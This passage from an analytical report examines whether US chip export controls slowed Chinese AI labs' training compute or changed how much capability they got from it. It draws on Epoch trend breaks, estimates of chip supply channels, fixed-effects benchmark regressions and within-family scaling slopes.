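Epoch's write-up gives no growth rate for the years before the break, but its other figures imply a minimum. Epoch calculated that Chinese models, growing at 2.9 times a year, would need about two years to reach the level that models elsewhere had reached by January 2025, which makes the gap at that date about eightfold. Running both trends backwards shrinks the gap to about 1.6-fold in October 2021. If Chinese compute had already been growing at only 2.9 times a year, the two lines would have crossed around October 2020, and Chinese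 labs would have been ahead before that. But no Chinese lab had a match for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, so Chinese compute must have been growing by more than 2.9 times a year before the break. How much more depends on how far behind Chinese labs started. Growth of 4.8 times a year would have kept the gap at 1.6-fold, so if Chinese labs were catching up, their compute grew faster than that. If they were ten times behind in October 2019, for example, their compute grew about 12-fold a year over the next two years.

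### What a search for one break can miss

The October 2021 slowdown is poor evidence that the controls reduced growth in Chinese training compute, because it came before them. Companies might have anticipated the rules, and the US had already restricted some Chinese firms, including Huawei in 2019. But Chinese labs could still buy the A100, then Nvidia's best AI chip, for another year.

The early date doesn't show that the controls had no effect either, because Epoch allowed at most one break. If growth had slowed in 2021 and again in 2023, the search could have reported only one date. Epoch also ruled out downward jumps because it considered them implausible for the largest models. Many such jumps wouldn't have shown up in its sample anyway. If a chip shortage had made labs train smaller models, those models would have missed the top ten and been excluded from the data, leaving the trend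 with fewer points but not necessarily a lower slope.

The 2.9-fold rate is also an average over 39 months, only 12 of which came before the first rule. If Chinese compute had kept growing 4.8-fold a year until October 2022 and then slowed to 2.3-fold, it would have reached the same level in January 2025. The two paths differ most in October 2022, by a factor of only 1.7, which is hard to detect when models in the same top ten can differ several-fold in compute. Epoch's method favoured the earlier date, but a sample of 49 models is too small to rule out the later one with much confidence.

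The data also end too soon to show much about the effect of the stricter rule of October 2023. A lab that loses access to new chips still has its old ones. It may spend months on experiments before a large run, and the run takes perhaps three months, the figure used in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek released V3, trained on H800s, 14 months after the US restricted that chip. Epoch's snapshot dates from January 7, 2025, two weeks after V3 came out, so most of the models in it were probably trained on chips bought before the October 2023 rule could have much effect.

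### Catching up, and running out of money

The simplest explanation for the 2021 slowdown is that Chinese labs had nearly caught up. A lab can increase its training compute 12-fold a year while it is far behind, because it only has to copy the scale of training runs that others have shown to be worthwhile. Once it reaches the frontier, it has to pay for bigger runs without knowing whether they will work.

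This explains why growth would fall to 4.8-fold a year, the pace elsewhere, but not why it fell to 2.9-fold. Something else was holding Chinese labs back, possibly even before the controls, and limited capital is an obvious candidate. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes Chinese labs' shortage of compute to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital projects in 2025 alone. But the controls also affect spending, because a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for a data centre. A regression that adjusted for investment could therefore remove part of the controls' effect.

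### How Chinese labs kept getting chips

Export rules should affect chip purchases sooner than they affect training compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates these purchases in H100-equivalents (a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100). The table groups the estimates by channel.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main period |
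|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and AMD's equivalent | 63,000 | | 2020 to October 2022 |
| A800s and H800s | 155,000 | | October 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20s and AMD's equivalent | 245,000 | | After October 2023, with H20 sales ending in April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Mostly since early 2024 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Recent years |

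The first rule did not cut the legal supply of chips. In the year after it, Chinese companies bought about two and a half times as much computing power in A800s and H800s as they had bought in A100s over the previous two years. They could keep using these nearly first-rate chips after October 2023.

Legal supply then stopped growing. H20 sales came to about 224,000 H100-equivalents in the 18 months after the second rule, or 149,000 a year, slightly less than the year before. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, worldwide capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If legal sales to China had grown at that rate, they would have reached about 510,000 H100-equivalents in the first year after the second rule. This gap is the clearest sign that the controls affected the compute Chinese labs use for training. The timing also fits, since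 sales levelled off after the second rule, which closed the A800 and H800 gap, rather than after the first.

Chinese buyers made up much of the difference with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, roughly as much as a year of legal H20 sales, and 480,000 in 2025. Its median estimate for the total through 2025 is about 660,000 (the medians for separate years need not add up to it), roughly a third of the computing power inside China. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch combined two methods. The first added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that such cases cover between 10% and 80% of the total. The second multiplied the number of black-market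 sellers by their likely sales. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank whose estimate inspired the second method, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

Trade records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch can't show which chips were in the servers or who used them.

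Rented chips are the largest and least certain channel in ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use them for large training runs, because the data centres are too far away. That seems wrong, since the chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, and their distance from the engineers matters much less. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one reader of the article pointed out.

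Epoch's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first model in the group reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. Huawei's chips were slower and harder to program than Nvidia's, and many Chinese teams used them to run finished models while saving their Nvidia chips for training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips made up more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

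### Why a chip shortage may not show up in training compute

Even a severe chip shortage might not shrink the largest training runs. The total number of chips in China did not limit the size of DeepSeek-V3, for example. An H100 or H800 working at 40% of its rated speed for three months performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so V3's 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have needed about 1,100 H800s, less than 1% of those that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies bought. If one lab had owned all of those H800s and connected them in one place, it could have performed about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time, about a hundred times as much as V3 used.

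Chinese labs share those chips with dozens of competitors, and each lab also needs them for experiments and for serving its users. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research computing at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, as they did at OpenAI. A lab short of chips can protect its main run by cutting experiments or limiting how many customers it serves. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that it is harder for export controls to affect a single training run than the whole AI industry around it.

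This is a problem for a break test that uses training compute as its input. If labs respond to the shortage by running fewer experiments, the controls could lower the intercept of the capability regression while the published compute figures stay on trend.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Evidence since Epoch's search suggests that Chinese labs have fallen further behind in training compute, but doesn't show by how much. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a newsletter from April 2026, Epoch AI says the gap has grown, "though not dramatically". This is hard to compare with the earlier trends, because even a doubling can look undramatic on a logarithmic chart. If those trends had continued, the gap would have roughly doubled in the 15 months between the search and the newsletter, from eightfold to 15- or 16-fold. Epoch also warns that the models with the most compute are not always the best ones,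 and guesses that the gap in total compute has not changed much. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American labs' advantage in computing resources at one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Estimates of national chip stocks are more recent but don't form a trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the United States' share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75% in March 2025 and China's at 15%, using a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises Epoch's October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips. The 15% and 10% shares aren't comparable, because the first covers known supercomputers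 and the second counts chips wherever they ended up. Both leave out of China's share the overseas chips that Chinese labs rent. ChinaTalk includes them and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the world's.

The outlook for Chinese hardware is worse than its market share suggests. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of the American site Colossus 2 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

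### Whether the controls moved the input

The super-exogeneity test needs a visible change in training compute caused by the policy. ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check on whether Chinese labs' total access to chips fell behind the world's. By October 2023 the labs had bought about 218,000 H100-equivalents through the legal channels in the table. By around the end of 2025 they had access to 2.8 million from all sources, so their access grew about 3.2 times a year, almost the same as the world's 3.3. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, implies growth of 2.6 to 4.1 times a year. The starting figure also leaves out older chips and any that Chinese labs were already renting abroad. A starting stock of 300,000 would lower the central estimate to 2.8 times a year.

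The controls probably held back legal chip sales from late 2023, but there is no good evidence yet that they changed the growth of Chinese training compute. The only published break comes too early to be attributed to them, and smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips may have replaced most of what the rules blocked. Without evidence of a change in compute growth, the first step of the test is not met, so a stable relationship between compute and capability up to 2025 would prove little.

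The November 2026 rule on rented chips may offer a better opportunity to test for a break, since rented chips supplied over a third of ChinaTalk's total. The rule has a 90-day grace period and a large training run takes about three months, so any effect on released models is unlikely to be visible before the middle of 2027.

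## Regressions with period and developer effects

The controls could have changed how much capability Chinese labs got from their compute, even if they barely changed how much compute the labs had. The largest regression that bears on this question is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the benchmark scores of 809 language models to their training compute. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their results to compute or to proprietary methods, and did not study chip controls. But their regression accounts for general progress over time and for lasting differences between developers, as any test of the controls would have to.

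### The equation and the data

The regression is

log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + error

The period and developer effects are fixed effects, so each period and each developer has its own intercept, but all share one slope, β. The three periods are October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Ten major developers, including three Chinese ones (DeepSeek, 01.AI and Alibaba's Qwen), each have their own effect. The other developers are divided into three groups by size, and the small developers are the baseline.

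The scores are for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and are corrected for guessing. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. Mertens and colleagues added closed models such as GPT-4.5 from other sources, sometimes using a third party's guess at the model's size and training data. They estimated compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. They left out ten reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute while answering, because the data don't include that compute.

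A tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a 0.79 increase in the log-odds of the score, with a standard error of 0.19. For a small developer's model from the first period, the fitted equation predicts a score of about 10% at 10²⁴ FLOP and 20% at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Compute explains 32% of the variation in log-odds and developer effects explain 14%, while 47% is unexplained. Even among the major developers' models, after adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile would need 41 times the compute to match one at the 90th. A test for a break caused by the export controls would have to distinguish it from this variation.

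### Turning an effect into a compute multiplier

A shift in log-odds is hard to picture, so Mertens and colleagues convert each effect into a compute multiplier. Suppose models from the last period beat first-period models with the same compute, *c*, by δ log-odds. The multiplier *M* is the factor by which a first-period developer would have had to raise its compute to get the same gain:

β × log₁₀(*M* × *c*) = β × log₁₀(*c*) + δ

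Since log₁₀(*M* × *c*) equals log₁₀(*M*) + log₁₀(*c*), the terms in *c* cancel. This leaves β × log₁₀(*M*) = δ, so

*M* = 10^(δ/β)

The last period's effect is 0.692 and the slope is 0.789. Their ratio is 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so shared algorithmic progress over the sample had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

This figure is uncertain. Sampling error in δ alone gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 16. The figure is even more sensitive to the slope, which is in the exponent. Mertens and colleagues find slopes of 1.10 and 0.47 in parts of their data, and the same 0.692 would be equivalent to 4.3 times the compute with the first slope and 30 times with the second. The figure also depends on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they estimate shared progress at 11 times.

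The period effects resemble a break at the second chip rule, but they apply to every developer, including those that could buy any chip. The middle period starts in October 2023, the month of that rule. Its effect is 0.702 and the last period's is 0.692, so all the measured progress comes between the first period and the second. When Mertens and colleagues keep only the 122 models from major developers, the two effects fall to 0.15 and 0.31, with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.23. Most of the jump therefore seems to come from smaller developers' models.

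Many of those models are weak, and log-odds exaggerate small differences between weak models. A corrected score of 2% is 0.70 log-odds above a score of 1%, which is as large as the period effect. The equation predicts a score of about 2% for a small developer's first-period model with 10²² FLOP, so a few extra correct answers could affect the results considerably.

### Do the Chinese developers stand apart?

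The table lists the developer effects from the full sample, measured against small developers. The multipliers come from the formula above.

| Developer | Country | Effect (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | US | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 |
| 01.AI | China | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | US | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | US | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
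| Anthropic | US | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.7 |
| Qwen | China | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| Google | US | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6.2 |
| Meta | US | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The three Chinese developers rank third, seventh and last by developer effect, so they don't appear to cluster. Their effects average 0.67, against 0.92 for the seven American developers. Taken at face value, that gap is equivalent to Chinese developers having half the compute. But when each developer counts as one observation, the 95% interval runs from Chinese developers being 11 times less efficient to 2.7 times more efficient. Without Microsoft and Nvidia, the American average drops to 0.72, and in the regression on major developers alone, the gap between the two countries is only 0.07.

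Nvidia's lead is partly due to how training compute is counted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training what was left to imitate the original. The data list Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, which excludes the compute used to train the original.

DeepSeek's last place is surprising, given Ben Thompson's argument that scarce chips made the company unusually efficient. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8 times the efficiency of small developers. It is also probably too low, because overstated compute makes a model look inefficient, and one of the study's appendix tables puts DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, nearly 20 times the usual estimate. Counting all 671 billion of V3's parameters in the formula gives that figure, but the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

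The small standard errors for Nvidia and Microsoft are also suspect. Mertens and colleagues clustered their standard errors by developer, a method that adds up each developer's errors and measures how much the totals vary. But giving a developer its own intercept forces its errors to add up to zero. Its standard error then mostly reflects uncertainty about the slope and the baseline, and hardly any of the random variation among that developer's own models. This would explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have the largest standard errors, because their models use far more compute than the baseline group's, so an error in the slope changes their estimated effects a lot.

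Even a clear gap between the countries would not have been evidence of a break. Each developer effect is a single number for the whole sample, so it can't show whether DeepSeek or Qwen became more or less efficient after a rule. A gap could also have predated the controls, as the fourfold gap Liang Wenfeng described may have. Mertens and colleagues say that they had too few observations to let the developer effects change over time, so any such change, including an intercept shift caused by the controls, ends up in the error term.

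### Did the slope change?

Mertens and colleagues let the slope differ between periods by adding a term that multiplies log compute by an indicator for each later period. The slope is 0.642 in the first period (standard error 0.252). Compared with the first period, it is 0.128 higher in the second (0.169) and 0.160 higher in the third (0.193). Neither difference is significant, and they conclude that there is no evidence of a meaningful shift.

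The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a large change in slope. For the third period, the 95% interval for the change is 0.160 ± 1.96 × 0.193, or −0.22 to +0.54. If the first-period slope was 0.642, the third-period slope could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.18, or from a third lower to more than four fifths higher. The second period's interval, −0.20 to +0.46, is only slightly narrower. If the slope fell to 0.42, a lab that raised its compute tenfold from the point where the old and new lines cross would do only as well as the old line predicts for 46% of its new total.

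The slope would have had to change by about 0.54 for this test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A drop of a fifth, as in the earlier invented example, would be 0.13 here, and the test would detect it about one time in ten.

The second period starts in October 2023, so its interaction term happens to test for a slope shift at the second chip rule, but only for all developers together. If Chinese models supplied a third of the information about the slope, a fall of 0.3 in the Chinese slope would appear as a fall of about 0.1 in the common slope.

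Even a significant result would not have shown that the controls changed the slope, because algorithmic progress can change it by itself. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. An improvement like this steepens the line relating capability to compute for everyone who adopts it, and labs with plenty of compute benefit most.

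It is less clear whether this happened between 2022 and 2025. Nearly all the models in the sample are already transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that several later refinements to the transformer helped about equally at every scale they tried, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from many benchmarks at once, has too few models across different scales to answer the question.

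### When the mix of models changes

A slope can also appear to change when the mix of models in the sample changes. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models at the median training compute and fitted each half separately. The slope is 1.10 (standard error 0.24) in the lower half and 0.47 (standard error 0.12) in the upper half. The difference is 0.63, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.2 if the two estimates are independent.

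The most likely reason is that the true relationship is curved, even in log-odds. Noisier compute figures for the large closed models would also flatten the upper half. Either way, an analyst who compares mostly small models from before a rule with mostly large ones from after it will see the slope fall by more than half, even though every lab is still on the same curve. The nine Chinese models in the earlier example have this pattern.

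Adding a comparison group can make the problem worse. If Chinese labs stayed in the lower half after a rule while American labs moved into the upper half, the estimated Chinese slope would be 0.63 higher than the American one. The controls would then seem to have made Chinese labs much better at using extra compute.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the base models behind entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A base model is the original that other developers adapt, or fine-tune, into their own versions. Among base models with at least ten entries in a period, China's Qwen models accounted for 8% of entries up to June 2024 and about 60% in early 2025. Over the same time, the share of entries built on models with 27 billion parameters or more fell from 12% to 1%. Country, size and date moved together, so if a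 regression omits one of them, the estimates for the others will include the omitted variable's effect.

This makes it hard to interpret two of Zhang and colleagues' results from these data. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. For MMLU-Pro, a curve fitted to one period predicted the next period well: the share of models above it was always within two percentage points of the intended 2%. This is some evidence that the relationship is stable, but their first period runs to June 2024, so it combines models from before and after the October 2023 rule.

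In a separate regression, Zhang and colleagues related the best scores to the number of parameters and allowed the effect of size to change over time. On MMLU-Pro, the effect rose from zero at the start of the data to 0.47 log-odds per unit of log size at the end. They give no standard error for this apparently large change in slope, and they caution that their plots of scores against size reflect which models people chose to submit and which benchmarks those people were aiming at.

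### A regression that could test a later rule

The sample that Mertens and colleagues used begins in October 2022, so it has no earlier data with which to test the effect of that month's export rule. They started there because earlier releases were too rare. Scoring older models on MMLU-Pro now would only partly solve this, since most would do little better than guessing. The sample also has less than four months of data after the December 2024 package of export controls, which is too little to test its effect.

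That leaves October 2023, or a later rule with newer data. Let *x* again be log compute measured from 10²⁴ FLOP. Let *China* be 1 for models whose base model a Chinese lab trained, and let *After* be 1 for models released late enough for the rule to have affected their training. The regression is then

log-odds = β·*x* + period effect + developer effect + θ₁·(*China* × *x*) + θ₂·(*After* × *x*) + γ·(*China* × *After*) + λ·(*China* × *After* × *x*) + error

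*China* and *After* don't appear on their own because the developer and period effects absorb them, provided a new period starts when *After* switches on. θ₁ allows Chinese labs to have had a different slope all along, and θ₂ allows everyone's slope to change, as it might with algorithmic progress. The two coefficients of interest measure shifts for Chinese labs relative to others: γ is the shift in intercept at 10²⁴ FLOP, and λ is the shift in slope. An F test of whether both are zero is Chow's test with a comparison group. Adding a term in *x*² and dropping models outside the range of compute that all the groups share would guard against mistaking the bend in the curve for a break.

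With developer effects in the regression, a developer helps to estimate γ only if it released models both before and after the rule, because otherwise its own intercept absorbs the shift. Three Chinese developers have their own effects in the study. DeepSeek and 01.AI released their first models in November 2023, a month after the rule, so only Alibaba's Qwen has models on both sides of it, and γ would measure whatever changed at Alibaba. A usable test would have to add other Chinese labs that were active before the rule, such as Baichuan and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

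The analyst must also decide what counts as one observation. Mertens and colleagues' sample draws on 770 leaderboard entries built on only 211 base models. Different people's fine-tunes of the same Qwen model aren't independent observations of how well Alibaba used its chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,981 American and Chinese models from the same leaderboard by the country of their base model, which is the right way to define a Chinese model for this purpose. Only 189 of the 1,981 models were official releases.

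With 189 independent models, the test would be weak. The 41-fold spread between models implies that the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds. The standard deviation of compute is about one order of magnitude. If the models were split evenly into Chinese and American, before and after, and all four groups had the same spread of compute, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a λ of about 0.41, half the overall slope. Detecting a fall of a fifth in the slope would take about 1,250 models. A shift in the intercept is easier to detect. With the same 189 models, the test could detect a shift equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.3. It could therefore just detect a fourfold change in efficiency, if real data were so well balanced.

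Zhang and colleagues ran the leaderboard's tests on 2,400 more downloadable models, released up to March 2026. Their results could extend the "after" period past the December 2024 package and the H20 halt of April 2025. But their breakdown by family lists 436 models with Chinese bases, and 402 of those are versions of Qwen. Many recent models are also reasoning models, whose scores depend on compute that the regression doesn't count.

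Jin and colleagues ran a comparison of this form around the chip rules, but they measured how often developers copied software repositories on GitHub rather than capability. They compared Chinese with American activity, and repositories related to language models with others, in the five weeks before and after each of four US policy events. Copying of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 a week per repository in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. Jin and colleagues distinguished the groups only by the time of day, and their window is too short for studying capability because a lab needs months to train a model.

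If labs save their largest runs for their best designs, the estimates will be biased, and a larger sample won't fix this. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that such choices also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. Developer effects remove the part of this bias that stays constant, but a chip shortage could make labs more selective about which designs get a large run. The estimate of λ would then be positive even if an extra unit of compute improved any given design no more than before.

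## Comparisons within model families

Comparing models from the same family avoids much of this selection bias. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with the same methods and data, such as Meta's original LLaMA models, which have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The largest has the same basic design as the smallest, so a better design can't explain its higher score. Families are therefore useful for detecting a change in the slope of the compute-capability relationship, but much less useful for detecting a change in its intercept.

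### What a family intercept removes

Giving each family its own intercept, or fixed effect, turns the basic regression into

capability = *a*(family) + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + error

Least squares gives the same *b* here as if the analyst had first subtracted each family's averages:

score − family's average score = *b* × (log compute − family's average log compute) + error

Comparing models within a family removes the intercept and everything else that is constant within the family, including its methods, data and release date. The slope therefore no longer reflects the tendency of newer models to have both more compute and better algorithms.

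Unfortunately, comparing models within a family would also cancel out an efficiency gain caused by the controls. In the earlier invented example, a lab that doubles its efficiency gains three points at every level of compute. The average for its model family also rises by three points, so the differences between its models stay the same. A within-family regression can therefore detect a slope shift but not an intercept shift.

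A model that is the only one in its family contributes nothing to the comparison, because its values equal the family average. Of the nine Chinese models in the earlier example, only the Baichuan2 pair and the Qwen pair would count, which excludes the two most capable models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

Families may also need their own slopes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families into a few measures of capability. Within each family, the main measure was almost linear in log compute, with an R² above 0.9. Their equations give each family its own slope and intercept, but they note that such fits often rest on only three to five models. With so few points, the slope can be very uncertain even when R² is high. If four models give an R² of 0.9, the 95%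 confidence interval for the slope runs from about zero to twice the estimate.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, use a stricter statistical model, in which families have different intercepts but the same slopes. They interpret the intercept as a family's efficiency at turning compute into skill, and can estimate it from a single model in that family. This works well for their purpose of predicting how a large model will score before anyone trains it. In a test of the export controls, however, assuming shared slopes rules out in advance a change in slope for Chinese families alone.

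### From family slopes to algorithmic progress

Family slopes can also help to measure changes in the intercept, if the analyst is willing to apply them to other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with the equation

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. This *k* is the gain per natural-log unit of compute, and multiplying it by 2.3 gives the gain per tenfold increase.

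The first step is to estimate *k* within families, where *b* should be constant. Three families, all from Meta, had enough data, and their slopes averaged 0.168. The second step is to calculate *b* = *C* − *k* ln(*F*) for each model and measure how fast *b* rises among the most capable models of their time. It rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by *k* converts this into log compute, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

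The result depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Family | Slope *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low slope raises the estimate in two ways. It implies that compute explains less of the past improvement and algorithms explain more, and it makes each point of algorithmic improvement equivalent to more compute. The researchers are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

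The main analysis leaves out distilled models such as Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which learn partly from another model and so have incomplete compute figures. Including them adds one Chinese family, Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15 and an efficiency gain of about eightfold a year. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 eleven months after the October 2023 rule, and the family's slope is within the range of Meta's three families. This is mild evidence against a large shift in slope.

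Ignoring families makes the estimate look more precise. Fitting one line to every model with a compute figure gives a slope of 0.22, with a 95% interval of only 0.19 to 0.24, and a yearly efficiency gain of 2.7 or 3.5 times, depending on which models define the frontier. But this slope is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute. The blog post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* instead tracks the least compute anyone has needed to reach a given score. Its estimates of the yearly gain are 16 and 60 times, depending on how it averages across capability levels. This method measures something slightly different, since small models can catch up by learning from larger ones.

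This uncertainty matters for the chip controls because an intercept shift is a departure from the trend in algorithmic progress. If a Chinese lab releases a family a year after a rule, its expected efficiency is four times that of the previous family using LLaMA 2's slope, and 20 times using LLaMA 3.1's. These estimates differ by a factor of five, which is more than the fourfold gap that Liang Wenfeng guessed.

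### Endpoint slopes from Epoch's table

More families have scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The slopes below are this report's own calculations from Epoch AI's table of scores and training compute. Each slope is the difference in score between the models in a family trained with the least and most compute, divided by the difference in log₁₀ compute. For LLaMA, the slope is (108.8 − 91.6)/log₁₀((5.5 × 10²³)/(4.0 × 10²²)) = 17.2/1.14, or about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute.

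| Family | Released | Models | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American** | | | | | |
| LLaMA | Feb 2023 | 4 | 4.0 × 10²² to 5.5 × 10²³ | 91.6–108.8 | 15 |
| MPT | May–Jun 2023 | 2 | 4.2 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²³ | 88.8–97.2 | 13 |
| Llama 2 | Jul 2023 | 4 | 8.4 × 10²² to 8.1 × 10²³ | 94.6–113.5 | 19 |
| Gemma | Feb 2024 | 2 | 4.5 × 10²² to 3.1 × 10²³ | 89.7–110.4 | 25 |
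| StarCoder 2 | Feb 2024 | 3 | 5.9 × 10²² to 3.9 × 10²³ | 84.0–102.6 | 23 |
| Llama 3 | Apr 2024 | 2 | 7.2 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 116.0–119.3 | 3 |
| Phi-3 | Apr 2024 | 3 | 7.5 × 10²² to 4.0 × 10²³ | 117.0–121.2 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 | Jun 2024 | 2 | 4.3 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 119.4–122.2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Jul 2024 | 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 115.2–127.8 | 8 |
| **Chinese** | | | | | |
| Baichuan2 | Sep 2023 | 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²³ | 92.3–100.2 | 30 |
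| Qwen | Sep 2023 | 2 | 1.0 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²³ | 104.8–111.8 | 18 |
| Yi | Nov 2023 | 2 | 1.3 × 10²³ to 6.1 × 10²³ | 102.1–117.3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek Coder | Nov 2023 | 3 | 1.6 × 10²² to 4.0 × 10²³ | 54.5–92.8 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Sep–Nov 2024 | 3 | 5.1 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 100.5–121.0 | 15 |

The LLaMA slope agrees with the estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Based on Epoch's work, that estimate is about 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit of compute, or 15 per tenfold increase.

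Many of the other slopes depend on one or two scores. The two Baichuan2 models differ in compute by a factor of only 1.8, so a one-point error in either score changes their slope by almost four. The same error changes LLaMA's slope by less than one. DeepSeek Coder's slope falls from 27 to 11 without its smallest model, for which Epoch's score interval runs from 29 to 78. Llama 3's very low slope comes from a 70-billion-parameter model that scores almost six points below its Llama 3.1 counterpart, although Epoch gives both the same compute.

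A regression through all of a family's models uses more of the data but doesn't solve the problem. Llama 2's slope falls from 19 to 16, with a standard error of 5.5, because the 34-billion-parameter model scores slightly lower than the 13-billion one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) warns that one anomalous model can produce large errors when analysts use small models to predict the loss of larger ones.

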